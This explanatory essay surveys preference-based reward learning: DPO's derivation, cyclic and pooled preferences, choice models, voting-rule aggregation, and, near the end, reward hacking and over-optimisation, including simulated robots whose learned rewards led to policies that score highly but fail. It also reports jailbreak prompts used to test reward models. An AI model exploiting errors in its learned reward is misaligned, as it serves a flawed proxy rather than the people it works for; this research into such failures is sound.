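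Comparisons also can't convey anything that the clips don't show. The standard robot rewards penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. A person watching a video can't see torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from the true reward before comparing the methods. An engineer who cared about wear on the motors would have to add the penalty back by hand.

In another test, the program gave the predictor the exact total reward of each clip instead of saying which clip had more. On the robot tasks, training on comparisons worked much better than training on these totals, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, neither version was consistently better.

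### Removing the separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, which needs no separate reward model, from the KL-penalised objective of RLHF. For a prompt x, the best policy π is the one that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the answers y come from π, and π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model. The KL term is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers. Dividing the whole expression by −β turns the problem into a minimisation:

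minimise E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]

The next step is to define a new policy, π\*, by multiplying the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that log π_ref + r/β equals log π\* + log Z, so the quantity to minimise becomes

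KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

Suppose the reference model gives only two answers, with equal probability, and one scores 1 point higher than the other. The best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if β is 1 and 99.995% of the time if β is 0.1.

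A developer can't normally compute π\* this way, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the equation for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The term β log Z(x) is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y_w over y_l) = σ(β log[π\*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π\*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

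This formula predicts the labeller's choice from the probabilities of two language models, with no separate reward. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of π\* and applies the same penalty for surprise that trains an ordinary reward model:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

### One preference pair under DPO

Language models give each long answer a tiny probability, so natural logarithms are easier to work with. Suppose the reference model gives a slightly higher probability to the answer that the labeller rejected. The invented numbers below show the policy partway through training, with β set to 0.1, the usual value in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

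| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability, reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Log probability, policy | −37 | −45 |
| Difference | 3 | −7 |
| Difference × β | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The values in the bottom row differ by 1.0, so the policy implies a 73% probability that a labeller picks the chosen answer, and the loss is 0.31. Before training, the policy was identical to the reference model, so both differences were 0, the probability was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

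DPO also weights each pair in the update by the probability that the policy currently assigns to the wrong choice. The weight for this pair has fallen from 0.50 to 0.27, so the pair now has less influence than one the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they tried a simpler method without the weights.

The numbers in the bottom row are rewards. Anyone with both models can calculate β log(π/π_ref) for any answer and use it as a score. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any reward function has an equivalent of this form, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. The two differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This difference changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

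DPO removes the separate reward network and the reinforcement-learning stage, but the policy still implicitly defines a reward function. The developer still chooses the Bradley–Terry model, the reference model and β. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.5 for summarisation, without much tuning.

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution. It doesn't show that they reach the same policy from a limited set of pairs, and experiments are needed to find out which works better in practice.

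### Preferences that no score can represent

RLHF and DPO both assume that each answer has a score and that people tend to pick the higher one. That rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles can arise quite naturally. Suppose someone picks whichever of two summaries is better on at least two of three qualities:

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
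| Summary A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Summary B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Summary C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Suppose a person comparing two answers prefers the one that is better on more criteria. Answer A is better than B on accuracy and brevity, B is better than C on accuracy and readability, and C is better than A on brevity and readability. A score r that matched these preferences would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Amos Tversky's experiments in 1969 showed that people's choices can form cycles like this.

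A reward model trained on cyclic preferences still assigns a score to each option. Suppose labellers choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and C over A 60% of the time, with equally many comparisons of each pair. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. These scores predict that most labellers' choices will favour A over C and C over B, which is the reverse of the majority preference in both pairs. A policy trained only to maximise the score would always produce A, even though labellers choose C over A 60% of the time.

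*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, by Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), uses a different objective for such cases, the von Neumann winner. This is a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy when each produces an output and a person picks the better one. Such a policy always exists, though it may have to choose its outputs at random. In the example, it produces A one-sixth of the time, B one-sixth of the time and C two-thirds of the time, which gives it exactly a 50% chance of beating any of the three summaries.

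Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a new direction in theoretical work on RLHF. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) turned it into a training method for language models and tested it on summarising Reddit posts. The method uses a model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. It then trains the policy to give answers that the model predicts people would prefer to those from a blend of the current and original versions of the policy.

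A policy that wins most comparisons doesn't always do well. Suppose a careful car never crashes and a faster one crashes on 1% of trips. If people prefer the faster car's trip 60% of the time when it doesn't crash, it wins 0.99 × 0.6, or 59%, of all comparisons. The faster car is then the von Neumann winner of the two, however bad the crashes are, because each crash loses it only one comparison. A reward function could make the crash count for much more. Wang and colleagues note that the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest reward if people's choices come from a reward and the environment involves no chance. That result doesn't cover this example, because the faster car's crashes happen by chance.

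### Goals that no reward expresses

People might judge the cars differently if they compared the risks directly instead of comparing individual trips. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) study goals based on such comparisons in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*. In their framework, the Direct Preference Process, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over whole courses of behaviour. Someone can rank "certainly slow and safe" above "fast, with a 1% chance of a crash" without giving either a numerical score.

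John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a reward can express one of these rankings exactly when the ranking meets four conditions. It must cover every pair and contain no cycles. Replacing one prize in a gamble with a better one must always improve the gamble. And if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B.

The last condition fails for a passenger who cares about safety first and speed only as a tie-breaker. This passenger ranks a fast, safe trip above a slow, safe trip, and both above a crash. If a reward expressed this ranking, some mixture of fast trips and crashes would be exactly as good as the slow trip. But a mixture is worse than the slow trip if it includes any chance of a crash and better if it includes none, so no reward can express the ranking.

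In practice, a designer would give the crash a huge penalty. If a fast trip is worth 1 point more than a slow one and a crash loses a million points, the system will accept a crash risk of just under one in a million to save time. A bigger penalty lowers this threshold but never removes it. In any single environment with finitely many situations and actions, a large enough penalty would produce the right policy, but to choose it the designer would need to know how small the available risks are.

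Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that the passenger's goal still has a best policy. One exists whenever the ranking covers every pair, has no cycles and meets the mild condition that replacing a prize in a gamble with a better one never makes the gamble worse. A developer could in principle find it by working backwards from the end of the task and choosing the best action at each point, much as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

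Without that condition, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, the best plan at the outset is never to take a certain action, but if a particular situation arises, the best choice from then on is to take it, so no policy is best at both moments.

These results assume there are no cycles, so they don't cover the three summaries above. They also concern whether a solution exists, and the paper doesn't offer a way to train a language model. But goals with strict priorities are common. The instructions Christiano and colleagues gave for the one-legged robot used height as a tie-breaker, which is close to a strict priority. The researchers then fitted a numerical reward to the answers.

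### Optimising with comparisons alone

Several papers from 2026 examine what an optimiser can achieve using only comparisons. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) doesn't assume that an objective function exists. It defines the solution as an option that is at least as good as every other. The paper compares three functions with very different graphs: one is smooth except at its lowest point, another is a logarithm and the last has a sudden jump. All three rank points by their distance from the centre, so every comparison has the same result under all three, and an algorithm that uses only comparisons will take the same steps on each.

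Their method uses comparisons to estimate which direction leads most quickly from the current set of equally good options to worse ones, then moves the opposite way. The number of comparisons per step grows slightly faster than the number of adjustable parameters, and they prove that no method could do much better. Applied directly to a language model with a billion parameters, the method would need on the order of a billion comparisons between versions of the model for a single step. It also assumes that every comparison is correct.

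Error-free answers can be less informative than noisy ones. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) give an example in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, restated here in terms of prompts. Suppose a developer can turn a setting up or down, and half of all prompts are about mathematics and half ask for poems. In one scenario, turning the setting up improves the mathematics by 3 units and makes the poems worse by 1. In the other, it improves the mathematics by 1 and makes the poems worse by 3. The developer should turn it up in the first scenario and down in the second. But a perfect judge gives the same answers in both, preferring "up" for every mathematics prompt and "down" for every poem.

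A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model makes more mistakes when the gap is smaller, so the size of the gap can be inferred from the error rate. If a small turn creates gaps of 0.3 and 0.1, "up" wins about 52.5% of all comparisons in the first scenario and 47.5% in the second. This inference works only if the judge's mistakes depend on the gap in the same way for both kinds of prompt. Chen and colleagues also prove that the number of comparisons needed to measure the best direction to a given accuracy grows with the square of the number of parameters, whichever method is used.

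Preference comparisons work better for some other tasks. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) describes a search method whose number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, as it does for similar methods that use exact values.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to language models. Its method, ComPO, is meant to fix a weakness of DPO, which can make the chosen answer less likely. In the worked pair above, the policy's log probabilities were −37 and −45. Values of −43 and −51 would give the same gap and the same loss, but the chosen answer would be less likely than before training. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be bad. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

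This tends to happen when the two answers in a pair are very similar. ComPO handles such pairs by making small random changes to the policy and checking whether each change makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update. The checks are automatic, so the method needs no further human input. ComPO improved on existing direct methods in tests with Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. It removes DPO's loss function for some pairs, but its theory still assumes a hidden objective that the comparisons reflect.

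### When learning from preferences is as easy as learning from rewards

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from preferences requires neither more experience than learning from rewards nor entirely new algorithms, even though a comparison carries less information than a number. They place an interface between the people giving preferences and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. When the algorithm queries the reward of some behaviour, the interface supplies an estimate.

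The interface keeps a list of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. If they all give nearly the same value for the new behaviour, it returns that value without collecting more comparisons. Otherwise, people compare the behaviour with a fixed baseline many times, and the interface converts the result into a number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for instance, a behaviour that wins 73% of the comparisons must have a reward 1 point higher than the baseline's. The interface then removes any reward function that no longer fits.

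With this interface, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in as many trials as it would need with true rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function might be, not on how long the algorithm trains. The interface also continues to collect comparisons as the policy reaches new situations, which the early-data predictor on Pong could not do.

The theorem assumes that a true reward function exists and belongs to a family the designer has specified in advance. The algorithm must tolerate small errors in the reward. The designer must also know the exact rule that links rewards to choices, and the output of that rule must always change at or above some minimum rate as the gap between rewards changes.

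Wang and colleagues show why the designer has to know the rule that relates the values of outcomes to people's choices. Suppose people choose outcome 1 over outcome 2 in 70% of comparisons, and outcome 2 over outcome 3 in 80%. Under Bradley–Terry, outcome 1 is worth 0.85 more than outcome 2, and outcome 2 is worth 1.39 more than outcome 3. Another rule fits the same percentages with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3. An action that leads to outcome 1 with 61% probability and to outcome 3 otherwise is slightly worse than a certain outcome 2 under Bradley–Terry, but slightly better under the other rule. More comparisons of the three outcomes would not show which rule is correct, because both predict the same percentages.

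The minimum-response requirement affects how many comparisons are needed. When one option is far better than another, people nearly always choose it, and their answers barely change if the gap grows. The number of comparisons required for the guarantee scales with the inverse square of the choice rule's smallest slope. Under Bradley–Terry, raising the largest possible gap from 5 to 10 multiplies that number by about 21,000. Wang and colleagues suspect that a better analysis could avoid much of this increase, but "little extra cost" is accurate only when the gaps are modest.

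When preferences don't come from a reward, two copies of the learning system can play against each other, each receiving a reward of 1 when a person prefers its result and 0 otherwise. If the person judges only the final state, such as a cleaned kitchen, existing algorithms for rewards that change over time can find an approximate von Neumann winner, a policy that is preferred at least half the time against any other. The algorithms still use numerical rewards, even though no fixed reward function describes what people want.

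The theorem is about how hard the problem is to solve once people have supplied the preferences. It defines success by the reward function that generated their answers. If labellers consistently prefer confident summaries to accurate ones, the "true" reward is a reward for confidence, and the nearly optimal policy writes confident summaries.

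## What must a designer assume about the people who compare?

The guarantees in the previous section hold only if the designer knows the choice model, the rule that determines how people answer. In practice designers guess it, and two designers who guess differently can learn different objectives from the same answers.

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't specify what people are scoring when they watch a clip, or how one person's answers relate to another's. The second omission matters because most datasets pool the answers of many people.

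### Two clips with the same total

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal, loses 1 point for each step, and finishes the task when it gets there. Two three-step clips start from the same place. The robot walks straight towards the goal in the first and directly away from it in the second. Both clips total −3, so a choice model based on summed reward predicts that people will pick each clip half the time, but almost anyone would pick the first.

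Most work on learning from preferences has assumed summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond instead to regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. In a task without chance events, the regret of a clip is

regret = V\*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)]

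where V\*(s) is the return from state s if the robot behaves as well as possible from then on. If the goal is 10 steps away, V\*(start) is −10. The first clip ends 7 steps from the goal, so its regret is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0. The second ends 13 steps away, so its regret is −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives σ(6), so the regret model predicts that people pick the first clip 99.8% of the time.

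Now suppose people do pick the first clip and the designer assumes they compare clips by summed reward. To fit their answers, the designer must give steps towards the goal a higher reward than steps away from it. The resulting reward function differs from the true one, which gives every step the same penalty. A designer who assumed regret could fit the same answers with the true reward function.

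The summed-reward and regret models also treat luck differently. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and pays out $1 on average. A clip in which someone buys a ticket and wins $1,000 has a high summed reward, but it also has a regret of $1, because buying a ticket loses $1 on average. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that both kinds of answer are useful. Answers based on summed reward show that winning is better than losing, and answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

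### What the answers can reveal

Knox and colleagues call a choice model identifiable if unlimited answers that follow it always contain enough information to recover the best policies. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. Only optimal behaviour has zero regret, so the clips that never lose to another clip are exactly those made up of optimal actions. Those clips show which actions are best in each state.

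The summed-reward model fails this test in some common situations. Adding 2 points to every step in the robot example makes each step worth 1 point instead of −1. Both clips now total 3, and the gap between any two clips of equal length does not change. People who judge by summed reward would therefore give the same answers, but the best policy is now to wander forever, because reaching the goal stops the points. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why researchers often give every run of a task the same length.

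Comparisons can also fail to show whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose a safe action earns 0 points, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone who judges totals without error prefers the winning clip to the safe one and the safe one to the losing one. Occasional mistakes would help here, as they did with the mathematics and poetry prompts. Someone who judges by regret prefers both risky clips to the safe one when the prize is 11, even the clip that ends in a loss.

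But the regret model requires more of people, who have to know roughly what the best behaviour would have been. Experiments can test whether people judge this way.

### What people chose

Knox and colleagues recruited people online to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Participants first learned that each move cost money, coins earned a little, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. The researchers designed the task so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best moves were often hard to work out. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

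The regret model predicted these answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively, for the choice people made, so neither model predicts individual choices well.

The researchers then used each model to learn a reward function from the answers. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With 180 or more, both models always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without those, the policies it produced did worse than random moves.

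### A learned advantage mistaken for a reward

Developers have trained successful chatbots while assuming summed reward, which is puzzling if people don't choose that way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. The usual method gives each step a number and adjusts the numbers until their totals predict people's choices. Designers call these numbers rewards. If people actually judge by regret, the numbers approximate the optimal advantage:

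A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then behaving as well as possible. The optimal advantage is therefore 0 for the best action and negative for any other, by the amount that the action reduces the expected return. In the robot example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because the robot needs one step to leave and another to come back. Three steps away have a total advantage of −6, which is the clip's regret with the sign reversed.

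Using the advantage as a reward is harmless if the best action in every state scores exactly 0. The total reward then can't exceed 0, and an agent reaches 0 only by taking a best action every time. Using the advantage this way can also speed up learning, because it is the reward that Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping method produces when V\* measures how promising a state is. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, a standard algorithm learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward.

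Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the zero point of the learned numbers, so the numbers may all be too high or too low. If they are treated as rewards, this error can change the best policy. Suppose every number is 1.5 too high, so that a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. The robot then gains 1 point each time it steps away and back, so the best policy is to pace forever. If the numbers are only 0.5 too high, each round trip loses a point and the robot walks to the goal. A designer who treats the numbers as advantages avoids the problem, because the robot then takes the highest-scoring action in each state, which is a step towards the goal in both cases.

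Knox and colleagues compared these two uses of the numbers in 1,080 simulated runs. The two uses gave different results in 75 runs, and in 73 of those they could predict the better use from whether any loop had a positive total. They found that it helps to include clips that continue past the end of the task with zero reward. This moves the best score in each state towards 0, though not all the way.

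In chatbot training, a whole answer counts as one action, and standard RLHF maximises the score of each answer separately, even in a long conversation. The code is the same whether the score is interpreted as a reward or an advantage. If it is a reward, maximising each score separately ignores the answer's effect on later turns, and Knox and colleagues find no justification for doing so. If it is an advantage, this method is correct, because the labeller has already taken that effect into account when judging the answer.

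This second reading assumes that labellers can foresee how a conversation will go. The distinction would also start to matter if a developer added up scores over a whole conversation. The chatbot could then learn to prolong conversations or cut them short because the scores' zero point is arbitrary.

### Changing people's answers to fit the model

A designer can try to get people to choose the way a model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits how they already choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with the delivery task. They taught all participants the same scoring rules, then tried to influence how some of them used the rules to choose between clips. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the target model, first for the control group and then for the influenced group.

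| What the researchers changed | Target: summed reward | Target: regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's total or regret | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught people to calculate it | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught it in one task, tested in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In the first experiment, which had about 40 people in each group, participants saw the number but were not told to use it. This experiment is a proof of concept, because a designer who could display the true total would already have the reward function. The other experiments had only 9 or 10 people per group. For regret, neither changing the question nor moving to a new task had a significant effect. In the new task, people who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned to add up rewards.

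The control group in the last experiment answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead moved answers towards summed reward by about 10 percentage points. In a follow-up with chance events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They meant to make people consider both the reward in the clip and the prospects at the end of it, but the question produced a significant shift towards regret.

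Closer agreement between people's answers and the assumed model usually led to a better learned reward. However, people who had learned to judge by summed reward did so more consistently, yet the reward functions learned from their answers often failed. The likely cause is the zero-point problem, because too few of the random clips in that experiment ended early. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons involving early finishes.

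In these experiments, the interface partly shaped people's answers, which is evidence against the idea that a comparison just reveals a preference that already exists. With the same scoring rules in mind, people made choices that matched summed reward 49% or 75% of the time, depending on whether the screen displayed a total. Some participants also set their own judgement aside. On a seven-point scale for how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, the summed-reward group averaged 4.2 and the regret group 6.3.

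The researchers supplied the values in these experiments and changed only how people expressed them, so the results don't show that people lack stable values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare collecting preferences to running a survey, where there is something real to measure but the wording affects the result. They also cite studies in which annotators who believed their answers would train an AI system overrode their own judgements to teach it good norms. In the delivery task, the researchers could check the learned reward against the true one. Open-ended chatbot answers have no known true reward to check against, so a designer who rewords the question can't easily tell whether people's new choices reflect the same values more accurately or reflect different values.

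### Costs, rewards and preferences

A broader criticism is that RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace its methods to control engineering, where an engineer writes a cost, such as the energy a machine uses, and a best solution exists. Reinforcement learning replaced costs with rewards, which still give the same number whenever the system takes the same action in the same state. RLHF then replaced the reward with a model of human preferences and kept the algorithms.

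According to Lambert and colleagues, the field also kept assumptions that suited costs and rewards, such as the idea that a higher score always means better behaviour. They list other assumptions that practitioners rarely state, including that pairwise choices are an adequate basis for human values and that a single model can represent many users by combining their preferences.

An essay in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes one cause of drift. People tend to like things more as they become familiar, so even a well-trained labeller's standards may change over a long job. According to the essay, fitting one score to such data is like learning in an environment that has several reward functions and no label to show which one is active.

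This historical and conceptual argument doesn't prove that the substitution fails. The work on advantages shows that a designer can misname what a system has learned and still get good behaviour. But the comparison with several unlabelled reward functions closely fits the case where a dataset pools the answers of people who want different things.

### One score for people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input. The labeller's identity is the obvious example, but the date and the instructions the labeller was following also count.

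If 80% of judgements favour one of two answers, a Bradley–Terry fit scores that answer 1.39 points higher. The gap is the same whether every labeller picks it 80% of the time, or 80% of labellers always pick it and 20% never do. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives a condition under which the formula would be correct for a group of people who each judge consistently. Each person must have a private bias for or against each answer, and these biases must vary independently and by the same amount. The condition fails when groups of labellers share an outlook.

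Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The fit puts B first and predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, when 60% choose A.

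The result matches that of a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. B averages 1.4 points per voter, A 1.2 and C 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores always rank the options as the Borda count does if every pair is equally common, the data are unlimited and each option can take any score. At the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the options by how often they actually win, as the Borda count does.

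### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

Now suppose that no one is asked to compare B with C. The remaining answers favour A over each of the others by 60 to 40. The fit puts A first, 0.41 points ahead of both B and C, which tie even though everyone prefers B to C. The objective has changed although no one's preferences have. If the other two pairs are equally common, B overtakes A when B–C pairs make up more than one comparison in seven.

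The same example shows how near-duplicates in a dataset can change the winner. Both camps rank C directly after B, as they might if C were a clumsy paraphrase of B. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. Adding C puts B first, because both camps prefer B to C and those wins count towards B's score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this is a natural risk with language models, since developers usually sample the candidate answers from a model that produces many versions of the same few ideas. How often the model repeats an idea can then affect which idea the reward favours.

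Data cleaning can change the winner too. Many developers collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that fitting scores to these labels amounts to using a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. A ranks first with two wins, followed by B with one and C with none.

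| How the designer collects the answers | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| All pairs equally often, every answer kept | B, A, C |
| No comparisons of B with C | A, then B and C tied |
| All pairs, only the majority's choice kept | A, B, C |

B may be the right winner, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Supporters see this as a compromise, while critics say it favours bland answers. A designer could defend either choice, but many choose without realising it.

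### Minorities with a lot at stake

Comparisons also omit how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 20. The average user gains 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour the answer without the information, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

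Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always correctly rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Doing so is possible in special cases, such as when disagreement affects every option in the same way. They add that discounting strong feelings can be an advantage, since a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

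Pooled comparisons also can't always reveal that camps exist. Suppose people compare three answers two at a time, and every pair splits 50–50. Half the population might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, or people might be choosing at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers.

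A designer may be able to detect that people judged by different standards even when the data don't record which standard each label reflects. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which half the labels record which answer was more helpful and half record which was less harmful, but they left out which kind each label was. In one version of the model, the answer itself accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and only 53% on the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data was a sign that the labels followed different standards.

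The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. For a model that gave each answer a range of scores, the figure was 13% when the researchers used a score near the bottom of each range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was then 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. When they used the same model's average scores instead, it ranked the harmful answer higher for 32% of the prompts. The improvement therefore came from using low scores where the labels conflicted.

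People who know how a system combines answers may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the 60–40 example, the larger camp could make its favourite, A, win by pretending to prefer C to B. The Borda scores would then be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B.

### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions, has studied these problems since the 1950s. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not its designers chose one. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want developers to choose the rule openly.

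Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining everyone's rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet three conditions at once: respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options using only people's views of those two, and not letting one person dictate the result. The Borda count breaks the second condition, which is why adding C changed the order of A and B. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three respected voting rules each pick a different winner. Every reasonable rule also gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences in some situations.

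One proposal adds an explicit vote to RLHF. A jury ranks the answers to each prompt, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. Another trains a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer. Developers could then simulate a representative population and combine its ratings, even if the original labellers were unrepresentative. A third has the simulated population pick a winning answer, or a few answers that together cover the main views, and trains the chatbot to imitate them.

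*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, which learns a small set of shared reward functions and separate weights for each annotator, then applies a voting rule to pick a winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) favours the von Neumann winner, or maximal lottery, as voting theorists call it. The maximal lottery would always choose A in the 60–40 example.

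These proposals make the rule visible and open to argument, but they don't settle which rule is right or who belongs on the jury. The simulated versions depend on how well a model can predict the views of people it has little data about. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model can combine preferences fairly and still produce a policy that fails to do so.

A developer can reply that a general-purpose model needs some way to combine people's preferences. A chatbot used by millions of people has to respond to each prompt, even if it chooses between responses with some probability, and not everyone will approve. Writing the reward by hand wouldn't avoid this, since the designer would then settle the disagreements alone. On this view, disagreement is a reason to choose the method for combining preferences carefully rather than give up on learning from them.

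A designer has less need to aggregate people's preferences when the system has the relevant context. For example, a chatbot can give information about the Pell Grant to a student who mentions her family's low income, without giving it to everyone. Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate systems for groups that disagree. But a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and separate systems with different goals could conflict.

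## Can a system exploit an objective learned from preferences?

The learned reward comes from a limited set of pairs, so it can be wrong even if everyone who compares outputs wants the same thing and the designer guesses correctly how they choose. It is most reliable for outputs that resemble those in the pairs, but training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, which may look nothing like those outputs.

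A reward model can fit its data well and still fail as a target, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Suppose a reward model gives far too high a score to one answer in a thousand. A check of 100 random answers would miss the problem 90% of the time, but a system that writes 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the top score would have at least one of these errors to choose from 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can search even harder, since each update makes high-scoring answers more common. Researchers call exploiting such errors reward hacking. Over-optimisation means training so hard on an imperfect objective that the score rises while the intended result gets worse.

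### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested preference learning under favourable conditions. Simulated robots had to reach for a target, feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers generated 324 trajectories by replacing between 0% and 100% of an expert policy's actions with random ones, then compared each trajectory with every other, which produced 52,326 preference pairs. They labelled every pair correctly using the task's written reward, which they hid from the learning system.

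| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The bad policies scored well on the learned reward, so the reinforcement-learning algorithm did not cause the failure. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 points under that reward, while the expert policy scored 124. Under the true reward, they scored −27 and 129. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification.

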